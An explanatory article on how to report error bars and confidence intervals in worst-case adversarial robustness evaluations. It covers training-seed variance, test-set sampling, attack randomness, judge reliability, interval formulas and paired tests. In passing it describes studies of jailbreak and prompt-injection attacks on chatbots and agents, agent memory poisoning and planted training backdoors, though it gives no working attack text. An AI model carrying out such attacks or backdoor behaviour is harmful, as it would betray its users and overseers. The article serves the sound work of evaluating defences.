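# Error bars in worst-case robustness evaluations

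## What a robustness score measures and what an error bar adds

Robustness evaluations measure how often an attacker can make a machine-learning system fail, and many produce a single percentage for one trained model. Suppose a team publishes an image classifier with a robust accuracy of 52%, meaning that it still labels 52% of the test images correctly under attack, and a reviewer asks for error bars. The team may object that an attacker will face this one model and pick the worst input, so the scores of retrained models are irrelevant to its security. The reviewer may reply that one training run is poor evidence for a training method.

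Both answers are reasonable, because they concern different quantities and the 52% could serve as an estimate of either.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

A neural network can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel the same photograph after a change too small for a person to notice. The altered photograph is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed, within stated limits, so that the system fails on it. Images are much studied, but adversarial examples are a concern for any system that someone has a motive to fool. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists malware detectors, spam filters, ad-blockers and voice assistants among the possible targets.

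They also give a reason for worst-case testing that applies even without an adversary. If a system fails on average once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of turning up a failure. Ordinary testing can therefore hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails, but a deliberate search for failures might.

The threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change. Without these limits a robustness score would tell us little, since an attacker who may repaint the whole picture can always change what it shows. The attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one. For example, someone who writes malware gains only if the detector labels it harmless. The threat model usually limits the size of the changes the attacker may make. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard of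 the same name for attack-resistant image classifiers. In the leaderboard's section for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images, the table with the most entries allows the attacker to change every colour value in the image by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Robustness evaluations usually assume that the attacker has white-box access, meaning access to the complete model, including all its internal parameters. Black-box attackers know less and may only be able to send queries and read the answers. The white-box assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that a defence should hold up even when the enemy knows how it works. It also gives a stronger result, because a model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands the black-box ones, while the reverse does not hold.

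White-box access allows a simple and powerful attack. The attacker starts from a random point within the allowed range around the original image and calculates, for every pixel, which direction of change would increase the model's error. The attacker then moves each pixel a small step in its direction, pulls back any that have left the allowed range, and repeats. This method is called projected gradient descent, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard tool of the field. Repeating the attack on the same image from a new random point is called a restart.

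### An average of worst cases

Mądry and colleagues also wrote down the quantity that such attacks try to measure. In their notation, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label, $\delta$ for an alteration, $S$ for the set of alterations that the threat model allows, and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The adversarial risk of the model is then

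$$\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The maximum inside the brackets is the highest loss that any allowed alteration of one input can cause. The $\mathbb{E}$ outside averages this loss over inputs drawn from $D$, the population the evaluation is about. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the adversarial risk is the model's error rate under the best possible attack, and robust accuracy is 1 minus that rate. A robust accuracy of 52% corresponds to an adversarial risk of 0.48.

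Worst-case robustness takes the worst case only over alterations to each input, then averages the results across inputs. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) compares this measure with a stricter one, the highest loss on any input that could occur. By the stricter measure, the classifier in the example has already failed completely, because one bad input is enough and the attack has found bad inputs in 48% of cases. Researchers report the average because they can estimate it from a test set, whereas the stricter measure would require searching every possible input.

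The order of the two operations, taking the worst case over attacks and averaging over images, also matters. If two attacks each break a different half of the test images, the model has 50% accuracy against each one. But an attacker can choose the better attack for each image, so the robust accuracy is zero. RobustBench's standard test, AutoAttack, follows this order by running four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

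The average and the maximum also require different kinds of evidence. A sample of test images gives a fair estimate of an average, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, no such sampling works for the maximum, and computing it exactly is infeasible for most networks. In practice, evaluators try a set of attacks instead of checking every allowed alteration. Since an attack can miss weaknesses that exist, the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. Certified robustness is the share of test inputs for which a mathematical proof shows that no allowed alteration changes the output. Such proofs give a lower bound on true robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that have a proof and that the model labels correctly.

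### Standard deviation, standard error, confidence interval

An error bar is a range, usually written with a ± sign, that shows how much a number might have varied. The term can refer to three different statistics.

Suppose the team tested its classifier on only 100 images and the model was robust on 52 of them. Each image counts as 1 if the model was robust on it and 0 if not. The standard deviation measures the spread of these results: $\sqrt{0.52 \times 0.48}$, or about 0.5. The standard error measures how far the average would typically move if the team drew another 100 images and repeated the study. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of images, or $0.5/\sqrt{100} = 0.05$, which is 5 percentage points. A confidence interval is a range computed so that, over repeated studies, it contains the true value at a stated rate. Two standard errors on either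 side of the average give a rate of about 95%, so the interval here runs from 42% to 62%.

With 10,000 images, the standard error drops to half a percentage point and the interval shrinks to 51–53%. The standard deviation stays at 0.5 because results still vary as much from image to image.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to two models that answer 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, where each model's correct answers fall on a random set of the questions. The expected spread in each count is about 5, so a lead of 2 is not evidence that one model is better.

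The calculation assumes that the test cases are independent and that future inputs will come from the same population as the test cases. The University of Edinburgh's *Error bars*, notes for a machine-learning course, asks students to check both assumptions. In a security setting, the second need not hold, because an attacker chooses which inputs to submit.

### Five things that could have come out differently

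*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) treats any benchmark score as one draw of a random variable, since a different arbitrary choice would have produced a different score. Arbitrary choices can affect a robustness score in five places.

One source of variation is the choice of test inputs. A different sample of images, or of harmful requests to a chatbot, would have contained more or fewer easy cases.

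The attack's search is another source of variation. Projected gradient descent starts from a random point, and a different starting point might have let it break an image that it failed to break. Croce and colleagues measured this variation for AutoAttack by running it with four random seeds on one fixed CIFAR-10 model. The average robust accuracy was 62.82%, with a standard deviation of 0.016 percentage points, or one or two of the 10,000 test images.

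The training seed is another source of variation. This number fixes a training run's random choices, such as the network's initial weights and the order in which it processes the data, so the same training method with the same settings produces a different model from each seed. Bouthillier and colleagues varied such choices one at a time, with 200 seeds for each, on five ordinary tasks without an attacker. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance as resampling the data. That ranking may not hold for robustness. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits, changing only the seed. At one size of allowed alteration, the networks' certified robustness averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points, although their ordinary accuracy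 hardly differed.

The running system may also add randomness. A chatbot normally picks each word at random, with more probable words picked more often, so the same request can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Some image defences add random noise on purpose. RobustBench excludes such classifiers, partly because standard attacks work poorly on them and partly because "correct under attack" needs a new definition when the model's answer to the same image can change from run to run.

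The judge's verdicts come last. A judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. Judging is trivial with images, where the evaluator compares two labels, but with language models somebody has to decide whether a reply is harmful, and evaluators commonly give that job to a second language model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) draws this contrast and treats the reliability of such judges as an open problem. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested several widely used judges and found that small changes, such as a different writing style in the replies, could add as much as 0.24 to the share of harmful replies that a judge passed as safe. An evaluator using such a judge could record a large drop in attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that succeed, when only the model's tone had changed.

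*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) goes through the evaluation of language models stage by stage and finds noise in the datasets, the automated attacks, the generation of responses and the judging. These stages match four of the five sources here. The remaining source, the training seed, is the one the team and the reviewer are arguing about.

Readers can interpret an error bar only if they know which source of variation it measures. For the CIFAR-10 model that scored 62.82%, the error bar from attack seeds is 0.016 points. The standard error from the choice of 10,000 test images, by the formula above, is about 0.48 points, thirty times as large. Neither figure measures how much the score would change with retraining. A reader who sees "62.82 ± 0.016" without a label could easily think the score is precise in every respect, when only the variation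 across attack seeds is that small.

Even when the source of variation is clear, the ± sign may not show which statistic is being reported. If 25 retrained models average 52% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of that average is 0.4 points, and both "52 ± 2" and "52 ± 0.4" are correct. The standard deviation is the relevant figure for a buyer who will train one more model. The checklist for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asks authors to state which factors their error bars capture. Recht (2025) quotes that wording in *standard error of what now* and objects to it.

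Repeating the wrong step can even produce a spread of zero. A system with no randomness gives the same answers to the same 100 questions every time. Even if both of Wang's models were like this, the lead of 52 over 50 would still be well within the chance variation expected from the choice of questions.

Repetition cannot reveal some errors. A judge that misclassifies every politely worded harmful reply as a refusal will do so in every run, and the error bar around the score may be tiny. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this a problem of validity rather than reliability, and consider it the more serious of the two in current tests of language models.

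### Three kinds of claim

The error bars a result needs depend on what someone wants to conclude from it. Chouldechova and colleagues give an invented example in which a new method for getting a chatbot to break its rules succeeds in 65% of attempts and an older method in 40%. The new method certainly did better on those attempts, but most people who publish such numbers want to conclude that it is better in general. For that conclusion, the two rates are estimates, and each needs an estimand, the exact quantity that the measured number is meant to estimate. If the two estimands differ in kind, no statistical test can make the comparison valid. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one.

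Security results support claims of three kinds, and each has its own estimand or, in one case, none.

A single input is enough to show that a system can be broken, provided the alteration stays within the threat model and the failure is real. If a malicious file gets past a detector, it doesn't matter how the detector would have done on other files, or whether a retrained detector would have caught this one. Error bars add nothing to this claim, although it is still doubtful if the judge of the failure is unreliable. If the system's outputs vary randomly, it is also reasonable to ask how often the failure recurs. A failed attempt to break the system is only weak evidence that nobody can.

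The estimand in the claim "this model is robust to this degree" is the robust accuracy, or the attack success rate, of one fixed model over a population of inputs. The test inputs, the attack's search, the system's own randomness and the judge can all make the measured value differ from the estimand. The training seed is not a source of error here because the model is already trained. If the team with the 52% classifier claims only this much, its reply to the reviewer is correct about retraining, but it should still report an error bar for the test images.

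The claim "this recipe gives more robust models than that one" is about the difference between two averages, each taken over all the models that a recipe might produce. Training one model per recipe gives a sample of one from each, and a larger test set only measures those same models more precisely. The University of Edinburgh notes explain, for ordinary accuracy, that a standard error computed on a test set describes a particular fitted model and does not show whether the method would work again. A reviewer's request for error bars is therefore hard to refuse when a paper makes this kind of claim. Bouthillier and colleagues found that, on the tasks they studied, the variance from arbitrary choices was of the same order as the improvements that successive papers had announced.

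A single number is often used to support both of the last two claims. Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench to identify the most successful ideas for training robust models, and its website lists entries under the heading "Method", but each score belongs to one trained model. In their published CIFAR-10 table, two neighbouring entries from different research groups have robust accuracies of 52.86% and 52.84%, a difference of two images in 10,000. These scores are enough for someone deciding which of the two models to download, who will probably call it a tie. Choosing between the two training methods would require knowing how much each score varies with the training seed, which the table doesn't report.

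## The argument that security belongs to one model

The team with the 52% classifier told its reviewer that an attacker would face one model and pick the worst input. Step by step, the argument behind that reply is:

1. The attacker faces one deployed model, whose parameters no longer change.
2. The attacker chooses the worst input for that model and does not draw one at random.
3. Retrained copies that nobody deploys change nothing for the attacker.
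4. The spread of scores across training seeds therefore describes nothing that the security claim is about.

A defender of this position could add that a single counterexample refutes a claim of security, however well the system does on other inputs. They could also object to the notation, because "mean ± deviation" suggests an attacker of average skill or luck. Retraining also takes a lot of compute, which is hard to justify if the extra models have no bearing on the claim.

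No author seems to have stated the argument outright. In public replies to conference reviewers who ask for error bars, authors tend to promise the missing runs or mention how much computing they would take. The closest statement in print comes from two opponents of the argument, Le and Cao, who found large differences in certified robustness between networks that differed only in their seeds. They expect some readers to suggest keeping the best seed "because the verification is for that specific model, not for the model architecture". The four steps are therefore a reconstruction, but security researchers do defend the underlying principles in print.

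### The principles behind the argument

Carlini and colleagues call adversarial robustness a "negative goal", meaning that a defence is effective only if no attack can get past it. Evaluators can't directly observe that no such attack exists, so they have to try as hard as possible to break the defence, and they gain confidence in it only by failing. Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary, who will spend whatever time it takes to develop the best attack. An average over random trials is weak evidence of what such an adversary can do.

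They also advise researchers to publish the trained model they evaluated along with the code, because results from a different model may not match the paper. Similarly, Croce and colleagues accept RobustBench entries without the trained model only temporarily. In practice, researchers attach the score to one particular set of parameters. If it belonged to the training method, they could publish any model trained with that method.

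The same guidance includes a checklist of common evaluation flaws, several dozen items long. The recommended steps include checking whether doubling the number of attack steps breaks more inputs and, in some cases, trying at least 10,000 random alterations of each input. All the effort goes into finding a better attack on the model being evaluated, and no item mentions error bars or retraining.

Nicholas Carlini applied the worst-case standard to a published benchmark in *A critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis* (2019). DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, had highlighted one defence for having the highest "average security" against all the attacks tested. Carlini objected that security differs from ordinary fault tolerance because it requires worst-case analysis. DEEPSEC also averaged results over different threat models, which Carlini called uninformative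 because no attacker would behave that way. The critique also lists missing error bars among DEEPSEC's faults, so Carlini evidently saw no conflict between worst-case analysis and reporting statistical uncertainty.

There is no conflict as long as the average is over the right thing. Averaging over attacks does weaken the attacker, but averaging over retrained models doesn't. Let $A$ be a recipe, meaning a training method with its settings, let $s$ be a training seed, and let $\theta_{A,s}$ be the model that the recipe produces from that seed. The expected adversarial risk of the recipe is

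$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\rho(\theta_{A,s})\right] = \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta_{A,s}, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The maximum is still the innermost operation. For every seed, the attacker sees the finished model and picks the worst alteration of each input. The outer average is over the randomness in the defender's training. So "mean ± deviation" across seeds shows how much the defender's result varies against a worst-case attacker, and the objection to the notation fails.

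### How authors answer the NeurIPS checklist

The NeurIPS checklist would be a natural place for security researchers to state the one-model argument if they believed it. Its statistics question begins, "Does the paper report error bars suitably and correctly defined", and accepts other appropriate information about statistical significance instead. A Yes requires one or the other "at least for the experiments that support the main claims of the paper". The checklist's examples of "factors of variability" include initialization, which depends on the training seed, but not the attack's search or the judge.

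Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning*, train chatbots to analyse the intent of a request before answering it. They answered No, and pointed instead to their "wide range of diverse attacks and settings", which covers 26 types of attack. Of the answers here, theirs comes closest to the one-model argument. For a negative goal, such as showing that no attack works, trying more kinds of attack is a better use of effort than repeating one kind. But Yang and colleagues also conclude that their method surpasses existing defences, and testing many kinds of attack cannot show how much that result depends on the training run. Computing time probably didn't prevent them from repeating the training, since it took about three hours on two graphics processors.

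*Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Spatial Adversarial Alignment* (2025) gives "the huge computing cost" as its only reason for omitting error bars. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) studies backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training. It omits error bars because each success rate comes from 1,000 outputs, which it describes as enough for a "stable empirical signal". The signal is stable for the model tested, because the standard error of a rate from 1,000 independent outputs is at most 1.6 percentage points. However, because the backdoor is planted through training, another training run might produce a different rate, and more outputs from the same model cannot show how different it would be.

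*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) answers No to the question about error bars and reports only the mean, even though the experimenters ran each experiment ten times to account for randomness. The omission is odd in a paper about how initial weights affect robustness, because ten results are enough to calculate a standard deviation without more runs. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which also studies the effect of training choices, gives the same answer.

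A Yes can also be hard to interpret. *Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026) presents a new attack on image classifiers and repeats every experiment with at least ten seeds. Its figures omit error bars for readability, since the standard deviation was "typically below 0.05 in absolute accuracy". If accuracy is on a scale from 0 to 1, that could be as much as 5 percentage points, which is larger than many published improvements. If the figure means 0.05 percentage points, it is negligible. The experiments attack already trained models, so the seeds presumably vary the attack and not the training.

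*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the different security problem of checking that a remote server really ran the language model it was paid to run. Part of its result is a mathematical bound on the chance that any dishonest server gets a wrong output accepted. The bound covers every attacker within its assumptions, so an error bar would add nothing. The paper also reports up to 48% more robustness to tailored attacks than the best earlier method. That gain was measured in experiments with particular attacks, so it can have an error bar.

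None of these authors argues that variation across training seeds is irrelevant to security. Most of their reasons concern cost or the size of the evaluation. Cost can explain why an error bar is missing, but it doesn't make the error bar unnecessary. Cost is also mainly a reason not to retrain, because a standard error for the choice of test inputs takes one line of arithmetic on existing results.

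### A demonstrated break

The one-model argument is sound when the claim is that someone can break a particular system, because the behavior of retrained copies could not invalidate that result.

The attacker still has to respect the threat model. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence that is claimed to resist alterations up to a size of 1.5 by one measure of distance. An attack that uses a different kind of alteration may be important research, but it doesn't break this defence, because the claim doesn't cover it. Within the threat model, a single failure can be decisive. If a model comes with a proof that no alteration up to a certain size can change its answer, one valid counterexample within that size contradicts the guarantee. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes audits that look for the inputs on which a model is weakest, and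 treats a failure as more severe when a smaller alteration causes it.

However, whether the break refutes the defender's claim depends on what the claim is. One broken model refutes the claim that every model trained by a certain recipe resists attack. If the claim is that such models are robust on average, the defender can reply that the attacker met an unlucky seed, and the attacker may have to break several more models to settle the question. This reply is often weak in practice, because many broken defences relied on gradient masking, which a new seed would be unlikely to fix. These defences disrupted the calculations that guide an attack, but an attacker who searched in another way could still find the harmful alterations.

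### A score for one named model

If a paper claims that one particular model has a robust accuracy of 52%, the argument is right that variation between training seeds doesn't matter. It doesn't justify rejecting error bars altogether, because the test images are still a sample.

Robust accuracy doesn't fit the argument's second step, that the attacker chooses the worst input, because it is an average over test images and doesn't let the attacker choose the image. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* makes this objection to standard evaluations, arguing that a robust accuracy of 90% "says nothing about the samples that are the easiest to attack". So the team has to decide what it is claiming. If security depends on the single worst input, 52% is the wrong number to report, with or without an error bar. If the claim is about how often attacks fail, it concerns a rate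 in a population of inputs, which a sample can only estimate.

*CIPHER* (2026), a test of how often language models write insecure cryptographic code, applies a worst-case rule to each program and then averages over programs. It counts a generated program as a failure if it has at least one vulnerability, on the principle that "Attackers need one flaw; defenders need none". Its main result is the fraction of programs that fail, which is an average. Someone comparing a model that fails 70% of the time with one that fails 66% of the time would therefore need to know how many programs the testers generated, even though one flaw is enough for an attacker.

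Mathematical proofs don't remove this kind of uncertainty. Carlini and colleagues point out that a certificate of robustness generally covers only a specific set of examples. The certified share of the test images is exact for those images, but it has sampling error when used to predict the share for new images.

Undeployed copies can help an attacker, so the claim that they change nothing also needs correcting. An attacker who can't see inside the deployed model may train a similar one and attack that instead, because adversarial examples often work on more than one model. Carlini and colleagues recommend that evaluators try such attacks, starting from a substitute as similar as possible to the defended model and trained on the same data. But a claim about the deployed model's security depends on how many of the resulting examples fool that model, not on the copies' own robustness scores,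 so this correction gives the reviewer no reason to ask for error bars across seeds.

A more serious problem is that a deployed model may change. If a company retrains its spam filter every month, January's score applies to February's filter only as far as different training runs give similar results. The company would want to know how much scores vary across runs, including the variation caused by new data, even though an attacker faces only one filter at a time.

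### A comparison of recipes

Most papers that propose a defence are meant to persuade readers to adopt the method. The one-model argument fails for that purpose because its third step treats undeployed models as irrelevant to the security of deployed ones. The model in the paper is usually an experimental one that nobody will deploy, and readers who adopt the method will train their own. If the third step were right, the paper's own score would be irrelevant too. Offering that score as evidence for the method assumes that the result of one training run helps predict the result of the next, and the spread across seeds measures how much it helps.

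Carlini and colleagues allow for this kind of claim. They list three reasons to evaluate robustness: to defend against real attackers, to test worst-case behaviour, and to measure the progress of machine-learning algorithms towards human-level abilities. They also write that the reason for the research should inform how researchers evaluate it. An algorithm is a recipe in the sense used here, so measuring its progress requires evaluating more than one model.

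Some researchers already treat their comparisons this way. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), which is about training classifiers to resist attacks that alter only a few pixels, reports the mean robust accuracy of four recipes over three training runs each, with spreads from ±0.2 to ±0.7. It concludes that the fluctuation between seeds does not outweigh the gains. This is plainly true of the widest gap, 65.5% against 61.2%, but less clear for the recipes that scored 63.0% and 62.1%. The paper's text calls the spreads standard deviations, while the table caption calls them variances. If they are standard deviations, the standard error of the difference between those two recipes is about 0.5 points, so the gap of 0.9 points is less than two standard errors.

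Three or even five runs may be too few to detect a real difference. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) compares a training method called Simple-PAT with four alternatives by the worst case for each seed. In one noisy test environment, five seeds per method were not enough to show a statistically significant difference. The experimenters then estimated the power of their test, which is the chance that it detects a difference of a given size. They simulated 4,000 experiments using the seed-to-seed variation they had observed, with each alternative's worst case set to 1.5 times as bad as Simple-PAT's. The test detected the difference in 33% of cases with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen. In the real comparison with fifteen seeds, Simple-PAT differed significantly from all four alternatives, with p-values below 0.002.

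The power estimates are rough because they depend on the variation in only five original seeds. But the study shows that worst-case analysis can be combined with statistics across seeds. Each model's score is a worst case, and the statistical test is for judging whether one method tends to produce better worst cases than another.

The low power also matters when interpreting a null result. With five seeds, a test would find no significant difference about two times in three even if one method's worst cases were 1.5 times as bad as the other's.

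### Choosing the most robust seed

A defender of the one-model argument could also reply that if training runs differ a lot, the team can train ten models and deploy only the most robust one, which makes the other nine irrelevant.

Le and Cao reject this argument for two main reasons. First, they say that choosing the best seed after seeing the test results is unsound because it tunes the seed on the results that are supposed to validate the model. Second, they argue that a model's robustness should come from having learned the structure of its task. If a different seed can produce a large gain, that gain is weak evidence that the method teaches models this structure.

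The complaint about tuning is correct. Suppose all ten models have a true robust accuracy of 52% and the team tests each on 100 images, with a standard error of 5 points. If the errors in the ten scores are independent, the best score will be about 60% on average, but the winning model would average 52% on new images. Testing the models on the same 100 images would usually make the effect smaller, because an easy set of images raises all the scores together. With 10,000 images and independent errors, the best score would exceed 52% by only about 0.8 points on average.

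This objection concerns the reported score, however, and the team can meet it by choosing the model on one set of images and reporting the result on another. If some of the ten models really are more robust, choosing among them is sensible engineering, and the second test gives a fair estimate for the model the team will deploy. Certificates also remain valid, because a proof that no allowed alteration changes a model's answer to a particular image doesn't depend on how the team chose the model. The team needs fresh data only to generalize from the certified share of the tested images to other images.

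Le and Cao tested whether a lucky seed's lead carries over to other images. It did so reliably for handwritten digits but much less so for pictures of frost on Mars. A team therefore can't assume that the winner on one set is the best model in general. It may have to settle for a model that is probably better than most of the ten, which is still a good reason to deploy it.

The doubt about whether the method works matters less to a buyer who needs only this one model. The buyer may not care whether its robustness came from a good method or a lucky draw, as long as it holds up on new inputs. But the doubt matters again if those inputs differ from the test images, because a model that does well by luck on one kind of image may have no advantage on another. Le and Cao's argument is a reason to test for this, but it doesn't show that a particular selected model will fail.

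Their objection fully applies to a paper about a method. "Train one model" and "train ten and keep the best" are different procedures that need different amounts of compute and have different expected results. A researcher who uses the longer procedure for a new method has to give the older method ten attempts too, or the comparison will partly measure the number of attempts. To estimate how well the longer procedure works in general, the researcher would have to repeat all of it, including the selection, several times. Running it once produces only one selected model, but it also produces ten scores, and the researcher can publish their spread without any more training.

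## Uncertainty from the choice of test inputs

The uncertainty from the choice of test inputs is the easiest to measure, because it takes only one fixed model. However hard the attacker searches, each input gives one result, which is that the model either stayed correct or failed. If the inputs are a random sample, the usual statistics for proportions give a confidence interval for the failure rate, but only under the attacks the team ran.

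### Intervals for a single score

If a model stays correct on a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independently drawn inputs, the standard error and the usual 95% interval are

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}, \qquad \hat p \pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}.$$

The standard error is largest at a robust accuracy of 50%, where the interval is ±3.1 percentage points with 1,000 inputs and ±1.0 with 10,000. An evaluator who attacks only a tenth of the test set to save computing time therefore gets an interval about three times as wide.

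The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation is poor when there are few results or the rate is close to 0% or 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known true accuracy and counted how often each type of interval contained it. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula can also give limits below 0% or above 100%, and if every test has the same result, the interval shrinks to a single point.

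The Wilson interval avoids these problems by computing the standard error from each candidate for the true rate instead of from the observed rate. It contains every rate $p$ for which $\hat p$ is within $z = 1.96$ standard errors of $p$, that is, for which $(\hat p - p)^2 \le z^2 p(1-p)/n$. Solving for $p$ gives

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

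The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Suppose an attack succeeds $k$ times in $n$ tests. The upper limit is the success rate at which $k$ or fewer successes would have a 2.5% probability, and the lower limit is the rate at which $k$ or more would also have a 2.5% probability. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but it is usually wider than necessary.

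| Attack successes | Usual formula | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 | 46.9% to 53.1% | 46.9% to 53.1% | 46.9% to 53.1% |
| 4 of 20 | 2.5% to 37.5% | 8.1% to 41.6% | 5.7% to 43.7% |
| 1 of 20 | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 16.8% |

The choice of interval makes no practical difference for an image classifier with thousands of test images and a middling score. It matters for tests of AI agents (language models that can act through tools such as email) because these tests are often small. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) makes Wilson the default for yes-or-no results in its software.

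An estimate from 20 tests is imprecise whichever formula is used for the interval. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a security study of healthcare agents, ran 20 attacks of each type on each model. For a 20% success rate, it gives an interval of roughly 8% to 42%, the same as in the Wilson column above, and it treats its results for individual models as indicative only. *The Envelope Layer* (2026), another study of agent defences, puts the smallest difference it can detect at about 43 percentage points with 20 tests per condition and 19 points with 100.

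### When no attack succeeds

Developers would most like to report zero failures, and this is where the usual formula does worst. A better approach is to ask how high the true failure rate $p$ could be if a clean result still had a 5% chance of occurring. The answer is the solution of $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which is close to $3/n$. With no failures in 1,000 tests, the 95% upper bound is therefore about 0.3%. (The bound is one-sided, so it is a little lower than the upper end of a two-sided interval.)

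Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, describe a defence that checks each of an agent's tool calls just before it runs. Their adaptive attack, which was designed against this particular defence, succeeded on 0 of 30 targets. If the targets are independent and representative, the upper bound on the attack's success rate is 9.5%, so the defence could be very good or could fail on one target in eleven. The bound applies only to the attack they tried, which they describe as reduced in scale.

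Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials without a failure would give an upper bound of three in a million on its failure rate. That bound is correct but 3,000 times the true rate, and lowering it to one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a failure.

### Comparing two models on the same inputs

Suppose an evaluator attacks models A and B on the same 1,000 inputs. The attack breaks both models on 450 inputs and neither on another 450. It breaks only A on 60 inputs and only B on 40. A's robust accuracy is then 49% and B's is 51%.

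Each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the models had been tested on independent samples of images, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{1.6^2 + 1.6^2}$, or about 2.2 points, and the gap of 2 points would be only 0.9 standard errors. Because both models were tested on the same images, an unusually hard set would lower both scores, and much of this shared variation cancels out in the difference, making its standard error smaller. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, an early guide to these statistics for language models, calls this gain in precision "free" and recommends paired comparisons wherever they are practical.

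McNemar's test is the standard paired test for yes-or-no results. It ignores the 900 inputs on which the models agree, because they can't show which model is better. If the models were equally robust, each of the other 100 inputs would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. With $b$ inputs broken only on A and $c$ only on B, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{60-40}{\sqrt{100}} = 2.0.$$

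The same data therefore give a difference of 0.9 standard errors when the evaluator ignores the pairing and 2.0 when the evaluator uses it. A $z$ of 2.0 corresponds to a p-value of 0.046, just under the conventional 0.05 threshold. The exact version of the test, which computes the coin-toss probabilities directly, gives 0.057. An evaluator should call this borderline evidence that B is more robust, whichever version of the test the software uses.

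Readers often compare two scores by checking whether their error bars overlap. Here the intervals, roughly 46–52% and 48–54%, overlap a great deal, even though the paired evidence is close to significant. Readers can't run the paired test if a paper publishes only the two scores and their intervals. They need the result for each input, or at least the two counts (here 60 and 40).

Occasionally the scores alone are enough to show that a difference is not statistically significant. The two neighbouring RobustBench entries differ by two images in 10,000. If the models disagreed on only those two images, the exact p-value would be 0.5, and more disagreements would raise it.

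*EvoSafeHarness* (2026) uses McNemar's test to evaluate a defence for agents. In each of 15 combinations of model and application area, the experimenters ran the same 70 attack tasks with and without the defence. Attack success fell significantly in 13 of the 15. Across all 1,050 pairs, 385 attacks succeeded only without the defence and 11 succeeded only with it. The net reduction is 36 percentage points, which is far too large for the choice of tasks to explain.

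Pairing requires both models to be tested on the same inputs, and some scoring rules prevent this. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao et al., 2026) tests attacks that corrupt an agent's long-term memory. It counts a query only if the model handles it properly without the attack, so each model has its own set of eligible queries. The paper therefore warns against reading the success rates as a direct safety ranking. The same problem arises with image classifiers if the evaluator computes each model's attack success rate only over the images that model labelled correctly before the attack.

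### Test cases that share a template

The calculations so far assume that the test inputs are independent. Benchmarks for language models often violate this assumption because their designers write a limited number of templates or tasks and turn each into several cases. For example, the benchmark of Pan and colleagues has 1,016 cases built from 235 scenario families. A model that resists one case will often resist others from the same family, so the cases provide less information than 1,016 unrelated ones would.

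The size of the loss depends on how strongly results within a cluster agree. If every cluster has $m$ cases and the correlation between two results in the same cluster is $\rho$, the variance of the score is larger than the simple formula implies by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

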